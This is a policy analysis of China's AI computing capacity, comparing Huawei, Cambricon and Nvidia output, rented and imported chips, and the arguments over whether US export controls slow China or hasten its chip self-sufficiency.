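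Whether an estimate should include rented chips depends on whether it measures the chips China owns or the computing power Chinese companies can use today. China could lose access to rented chips, and a US rule of November 2026 now restricts renting them. King (2026) estimates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could already be raising China's AI computing power by more than 60%. ChinaTalk's figures imply an increase of 56%. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This is not very convincing, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and ByteDance reportedly trained its Seed models on an American cloud.

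Expected chip production in 2026 is more lopsided than existing computing capacity. Epoch AI converts Huawei's expected output of 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips to 23 million H100e. Nvidia is on course to produce more computing power in one year than the whole world had at the end of 2025. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% using the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia. Even 130,000 H100e from Cambricon would add only about half a percentage point. China's share of the world's computing capacity will probably fall unless it imports or rents much more.

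### The imports that mostly did not arrive

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, forecast how much computing power China would acquire in 2026. His central figure was equivalent to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. At about 2.5 H100e per Blackwell-generation chip such as the B300, that is roughly 800,000 H100e. Grunewald expected about 60% to be legally imported Nvidia H200s and about 25% to be Huawei chips made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad through intermediaries. He left out Cambricon, but adding its 64,000 to 130,000 H100e would not have changed the total much.

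The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, so Grunewald's forecast implied imports of around 480,000 H200s. Washington had approved sales to about ten Chinese firms, but few of the chips entered mainland China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the quantity was "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first limited deliveries reached the mainland in August. Most of each company's allowance, which James understands to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

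By early November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200s, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. These figures come from unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips. It had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China under licence in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

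The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. An eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan on China's unofficial market in late 2025, or roughly $37,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy only about 65,000 chips. To buy 600,000 with that amount, the price would have to be $4,000 a chip. Either Nvidia did not record most of the Hong Kong chips as sales in that quarter or the sources overstated the stockpile.

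Grunewald's forecast was also wrong about Huawei, but this time it was too low. A quarter of his total is about 200,000 H100e, less than a quarter of what Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make. The two errors may offset each other, leaving his total roughly right.

Beijing could still change the total quickly. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, letting them into mainland China would add about 14 times as much computing power as ChinaTalk attributes to Cambricon. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s. These are weaker Nvidia cards that US rules allow, and none of the totals above include them.

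### From peak speed to useful work

An H100e figure measures how fast a chip can do arithmetic under ideal conditions. It doesn't account for memory, software or the links between chips. For example, the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with US rules, counts as only 0.15 H100e, so the 1.5 million H20s that China bought come to 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference.

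Chinese chips tend to do worse in practice than their H100e figures suggest, particularly in training. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300, a recent Blackwell chip that is about five times as fast on paper. Cunningham uses a model to estimate that the GB300 does about three times as much inference but eight to ten times as much training, because training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. On that estimate, H100e overstates the Huawei chip's value for training by a factor of nearly two. Software adds to the problem. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training while they can get them. H100e may well overstate the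 value of Cambricon's chips for training by a similar amount.

Large data centres provide some evidence of how many chips China is using at a single site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Moving fans on the cooling towers suggest when each building began operating, and Epoch AI combines this with estimates of cooling power, company statements and reports of how full the racks are. It estimates that Horinger grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. The August 2026 figure is nearly twice ChinaTalk's figure for all of Cambricon's chips.

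The campus is small by American standards, with 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. This puts Colossus 2 at almost 1.2 million H100e, more than all the Chinese-designed chips in ChinaTalk's count. Horinger's buildings have taken about two years to go from the start of shell construction to full operation, so new chips can take a long time to become useful. The satellite images cannot show whether Huawei uses the campus for training or inference.

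The best evidence that Chinese chips can handle a large training run comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. In mid-2026 it released LongCat-2.0, a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Meituan said it had trained and run the model entirely on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips, according to The Next Web's *China's Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. Meituan's technical description, *LongCat-2.0*, says the training took "millions of accelerator-days" and never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model, but it does not name the chip.

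Cunningham checked whether the claim was feasible. LongCat-2.0 uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and it trained on 35 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter used, which gives about 10²⁵ operations in total. Meituan said each chip had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. This rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests its older Ascend 910B or something similar. If the chips did useful work at 30% of their peak speed, as Huawei reported for one of its own training runs, 50,000 of them would have needed about a month, allowing for interruptions.

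Cunningham concludes that the claim is feasible and consistent, but Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or how much of the chips' speed it used. The model's quality is also unclear. According to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*, LongCat beats Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two coding tests, though not Anthropic's best models of the time. But Meituan ran LongCat's tests itself, and Cunningham says third-party tests place it nearer to smaller models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

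If Meituan did use 910Bs, its cluster came to only about 17,000 H100e. Cambricon's chips add up to more than twice that, but they belong to many customers. Cunningham also points out that developers cannot simply combine them with Huawei's for a single training run, because the two companies' chips use different software, number formats and connections. Cambricon's chips could still do inference, fine-tuning and smaller experiments, which would free Huawei's for the largest runs. This could help considerably, since Cunningham estimates that the final training run may take a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model.

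ByteDance is the customer most likely to have enough Cambricon chips for a large training run of its own. If it did order 200,000 Siyuan 590s, as Caixin reported, a quarter of them in one data centre would roughly match Meituan's cluster on paper.

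## Judging whether export controls slow China or speed its self-sufficiency

Export controls may make China want self-sufficiency more and also delay it, though people who argue about the controls often treat these claims as incompatible. Keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China raises demand for Chinese chips, because it gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei or Cambricon. But restrictions on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit how many chips Huawei and Cambricon can supply.

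Analysts need separate evidence to judge the limits on Nvidia's chips and the limits on the chipmaking tools SMIC can buy. A surge in Cambricon's orders is evidence about the chip limits but not the tool limits.

### Limits on tools and memory

Analysts who disagree about whether to sell chips to China mostly agree on restricting its access to chipmaking tools. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* calls the chip controls largely a failure, but supports allied limits on the most advanced chipmaking machines because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". In CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell explain that toolmakers build few machines, and each is heavy and needs expert installation and upkeep, while chips are small, made by the millions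 and easy to smuggle.

Gregory Allen of CSIS considers the controls on chipmaking tools the most important. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he told a Senate subcommittee that Chinese chipmakers might equal or nearly equal the world's best if Washington had not blocked their access to extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. SMIC reportedly ordered one in April 2018 but never received it.

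However, Chinese firms have also got around the controls on chipmaking tools. In Allen's earlier CSIS report on DeepSeek and Huawei, industry sources said that SMIC mainly lacked American machines for etching, deposition and inspection. Two Chinese chip firms, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such machines legally by promising to make only older kinds of chip. They then sold some to SMIC, which aimed to raise its 7-nanometre capacity from 20,000 wafers a month to 50,000 by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis's later figure of 45,000 suggests that it came close. The controls have kept SMIC on an old process, but have done less to limit how many wafers it makes. Allen concludes that controls can "slow and disrupt" China's efforts but not stop them.

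In September 2023, soon after Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, SemiAnalysis declared in a headline that US sanctions had failed. In 2025 its analysts argued that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was holding Huawei's output far below what its supply of dies would allow. These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because Washington tightened its controls in October 2023 and restricted HBM in December 2024. They also concern different capabilities. A phone processor is small and needs no HBM, so Huawei's phone showed that SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips, but not that China could make AI accelerators in large numbers. The 2025 judgment overstated the constraint, since Huawei has partly designed around the shortage.

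### The case for keeping Nvidia's best chips out

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, CFR's Chris McGuire argues that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia and that Washington should therefore keep its controls. He wrote in December 2025, just after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China. To compare the two companies, he multiplied each one's expected chip output by the speed of its chips. His median case for Huawei starts from the high end of public estimates for 2025 and assumes further growth, and his high case doubles the median.

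| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, median case | under 3% | – | 1% |
| The same, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its share still falls, mainly because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire expects Nvidia's best chip to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times as powerful by late 2027, based on the two companies' published plans.

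McGuire's forecast has held up well so far. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026 falls between his two cases, and its estimate of Huawei's total computing power, just under 4% of Nvidia's, matches his high case.

McGuire covers Cambricon only in an appendix. He calculates that 300,000 Siyuan 590s would provide 12% as much computing power as Huawei's chips, but he compares Cambricon's hopes for 2026 with a high estimate for Huawei in 2025. Using 2026 figures for both companies would roughly halve that percentage.

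McGuire's case for refusing to sell US chips to China relies on how much computing power imports could add, because a wide gap with Nvidia does not by itself justify refusing. He estimates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of computing power that its own annual chip production would not match until 2028 or 2029.

Janet Egan and James Sanders reach a similar conclusion in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). The US rule of January 2026 caps each chip's sales to China at half its US sales. They calculate that this would allow the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. They doubt the rule's safeguards would work, partly because the rule relies on Chinese cloud companies to screen and report their own customers. They favour "continued strong AI chip export controls".

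Egan and Sanders put the cap at more than twice China's expected output for 2026, which they estimated at 390,000 H200-equivalents by averaging forecasts from SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg. That comparison is out of date because Epoch AI now expects Huawei alone to produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H200s. Imports up to the cap would still roughly double China's new supply, rather than more than triple it as the older estimate implied.

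### The case that chip limits backfire

ITIF argues that American chip companies need worldwide sales to fund their next products. When Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss, and Chinese designers gained customers who could no longer count on American supply.

Allen replies that Nvidia has had more orders than it can fill since 2022, so other customers, mostly American, bought the chips that China could not. This argument is good for chips that Nvidia can sell anywhere but weaker for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China. It would no longer hold if the global shortage ended.

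ITIF's evidence that controls sped up Chinese production is less convincing. ITIF notes that Huawei moved from a TSMC-made chip in 2019 to the Ascend 910B, made in mainland China, by 2022. But Huawei used shell companies to get 2 million to 3 million Ascend dies from TSMC, according to Allen and McGuire. Much of what looked like Chinese substitution was therefore Taiwanese manufacturing. ITIF also describes the H20 as comparable to the H100, although the H20's peak speed is only about 15% of the H100's.

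Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell accept that controls set China back, but call them "at best a short-term palliative". In their view, Chinese companies don't need to match the best Western chips, because products that are nearly as good can win customers at home and fund the next generation. Cambricon's recent profits fit this account. They also suggest that China could leap ahead with new materials, but their examples, such as a carbon-nanotube chip, are laboratory results from March 2025 and are weak evidence about mass production. They want more public spending on Western chip research and do not call for an end to controls.

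### What Beijing wanted anyway

China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips long before October 2022. Its 2015 plan, *Made in China 2025*, set targets for the industry. ITIF lists national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The increase was larger after the 2022 controls (69%) than before them (47%), which is consistent with ITIF's view, but three funds are too few to show that the controls caused the larger increase.

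Allen argues that wanting self-sufficiency is not the same as achieving it. China came to dominate solar manufacturing without any US controls on the equipment, and Tesla's Shanghai factory helped build up the suppliers that now serve its Chinese rivals. Allen also cites a Bernstein Research review that found China was likely to beat its 2025 goals for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. He thinks the difficulty of each technology explains this pattern better than the controls do.

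He concedes that American pressure made China try harder. After Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, Chinese leaders put more weight on self-reliance. In 2019, before any significant controls applied to it, the memory maker YMTC began replacing American suppliers, with more than 800 people working full time on the effort. So a policy that predates 2022 may still be partly a response to the United States.

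Beijing has also kept out Nvidia chips. Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, but Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip. They later told companies to avoid the H200 "unless necessary", and customs officials reportedly said it could not enter the country. McGuire thought China's refusal of such chips was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". That explanation now looks less likely, because Beijing was still holding up large-scale H200 imports in November 2026.

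Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) gives a better explanation. Chinese officials saw Washington ban the H20 after companies had built around it, and they expect the same to happen again. They also want to protect Chinese chip designers, much as they kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while China UnionPay caught up. The comparison is limited because UnionPay, unlike chip designers, did not need machines that foreign governments refused to sell. The article's claim that American companies have "exactly zero" market share is also overstated, because some H200s have reached China since it appeared in June.

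Wendy Chang, in MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, calls Beijing's push for domestic chips "a giant bet" that domestic technology can compete and that AI development will not suffer. Beijing tries to offset Chinese chips' lower efficiency by offering cheaper energy to data centres that use them, but the chips are still not as good or as plentiful as Western ones. If the bet fails, Chinese AI developers will suffer much of the damage.

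### Cambricon as a test

Cambricon has lost access to foreign foundries and gained customers who cannot easily buy Nvidia's chips, so it ought to be a good test of the claims that export controls slow China and that they speed its self-sufficiency. Its revenue rose more than fivefold in 2025, when Washington and then Beijing obstructed sales of Nvidia's H20. Chinese companies will evidently buy large numbers of Cambricon's chips when Nvidia's are hard to get.

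Cambricon's run of profitable quarters started in late 2024, while Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H20, so Nvidia's retreat doesn't explain when the growth began. SMIC had begun making the Siyuan 590 in volume only a few months earlier, more than a year and a half after Washington put Cambricon on the Entity List. SMIC's production probably mattered at least as much to Cambricon's growth as Nvidia's retreat did.

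Supply still limits Cambricon, and Huawei makes the problem worse. Allen's industry sources told him that Huawei has more influence over SMIC than any other customer and can restrict how much capacity its Chinese rivals get. Export controls on chipmaking tools make that influence more valuable by keeping capacity scarce.

This evidence doesn't show how Cambricon would have done without export controls. It could have used TSMC's newer processes and bought HBM freely, but it would have had to compete with Nvidia's best chips, so it might have sold more than it does now or far less.

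Chinese AI chips might have had a protected market even without US controls. In 2019, Beijing ordered government offices and many state companies to stop using foreign technology within three years. That same year, Huawei launched a 7-nanometre AI chip made by TSMC, a year before Nvidia had one. But Huawei was much larger than Cambricon and could have taken most of the protected market.

### Why a high market share can go with less computing power

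TrendForce projects that Chinese designers will have 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Market share, however high, is a poor measure of how much computing power China will have, because the domestic share also rises when imports fall.

The domestic share of China's AI card market can rise even as the country buys fewer cards. According to IDC, Chinese designers supplied 1.65 million of about 4 million cards in 2025, or 41%. If they sold the same number the next year while imports fell from 2.35 million cards to about 183,000, the domestic share would rise to 90%, but China would buy fewer than half as many cards as before. If domestic sales and imports both doubled instead, the share would stay at 41% while China added twice as much computing power.

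The domestic share also counts a Siyuan 590 the same as an H200, which is almost three times as fast, and leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A high share is good evidence that Beijing has reduced its dependence on Nvidia, but China's total computing capacity could be smaller as a result.

### The AI race and the gap between models

Many of these analysts describe the United States and China as being in a race. Allen compares it to the space race and writes that controls have given the United States time to "win the race to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks). He thinks even very aggressive controls would give the United States a lead of no more than a year or two. McGuire warns against giving away a "commanding lead". If the race is to build the most capable model first, the largest training runs matter most, and Cambricon's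 chips matter less because companies probably use them mainly for inference.

In *Red Lines*, a CNAS study, Daniel Remler (2026) objects that treating AI as a race hides the absolute risk. A Chinese model that can carry out a cyberattack on its own is dangerous whether or not an American model is better. Remler also thinks that rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He still supports export controls and says they have limited Chinese companies' ability to train and run models.

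Brookings argues that Beijing cares more about spreading useful AI through the economy than about winning a race to build the best model, and that Chinese models cost about a sixth as much to use as American ones. That would make inference chips like Cambricon's more important. But Brookings goes too far in calling the improvement from one generation of models to the next marginal, because models have advanced quickly in 2026.

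China appears to trail the United States by much more in computing power than in AI models. Remler cites an Institute for Progress estimate that US computing capacity would be more than ten times China's without exports of advanced chips. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights is about three months behind the best public American ones.

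Part of the explanation is how fast the whole field moves. Allen cites Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used for AI was growing 4.6-fold a year, while better methods tripled the productivity of each unit annually, for combined growth of about 13.8-fold a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 10 or 11 months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power might therefore be less than a year behind, assuming both have equally good methods and grow at the same rate.

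Chinese developers can shorten the lag further through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Remler considers this China's most important way around the controls. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek did this, and DeepSeek's early models often identified themselves as ChatGPT.

Companies that use distillation still need chips to serve millions of users. DeepSeek had outages and stopped accepting new users when its app took off in early 2025, and Allen thinks a lack of computing power is a more likely cause than the cyberattacks DeepSeek blamed. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, has said it is "pushing every chip to its limit just to serve inference". Export controls could therefore seriously restrict how widely Chinese companies can offer their best models, even if those models are only a short time behind their competitors.

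### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until recently, Chinese companies could get around the shortage by renting Nvidia chips abroad, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes qualifying American companies.

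The rule could send a lot of demand back to China. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that Chinese companies have offshore access to about a million H100-equivalents, more than a third of all the computing power available to them, though Brookings wrote in June that the scale of this access seemed marginal. Replacing a tenth of ChinaTalk's total with Siyuan 590s would take roughly 290,000 chips, probably more than Cambricon will sell in 2026.

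How much of this demand reaches Cambricon depends partly on an exemption. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), the rule is likely to hurt Chinese companies that train models abroad, but it exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. If officials read the exemption broadly, ByteDance, a social media company and reportedly Cambricon's biggest customer, may have little need to replace its rented chips.

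SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and run inference abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would help Cambricon less than training abroad and running inference in China, because its chips are better suited to inference. Developers moving training to China would probably look first for Nvidia's or Huawei's chips.

The rule also sets stricter conditions for foreign foundries and packaging companies that work for Chinese chip designers. Shares in Biren, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads fell after the announcement, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. An industry analyst told Yicai that the restrictions could hurt such companies in the short term but speed up the development of Chinese foundries and toolmakers.

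Cambricon has less to lose directly, because the Entity List had already cut it off from foreign foundries. But if its rivals move more of their production to SMIC, Cambricon will face more competition for wafers just as demand for its chips increases.
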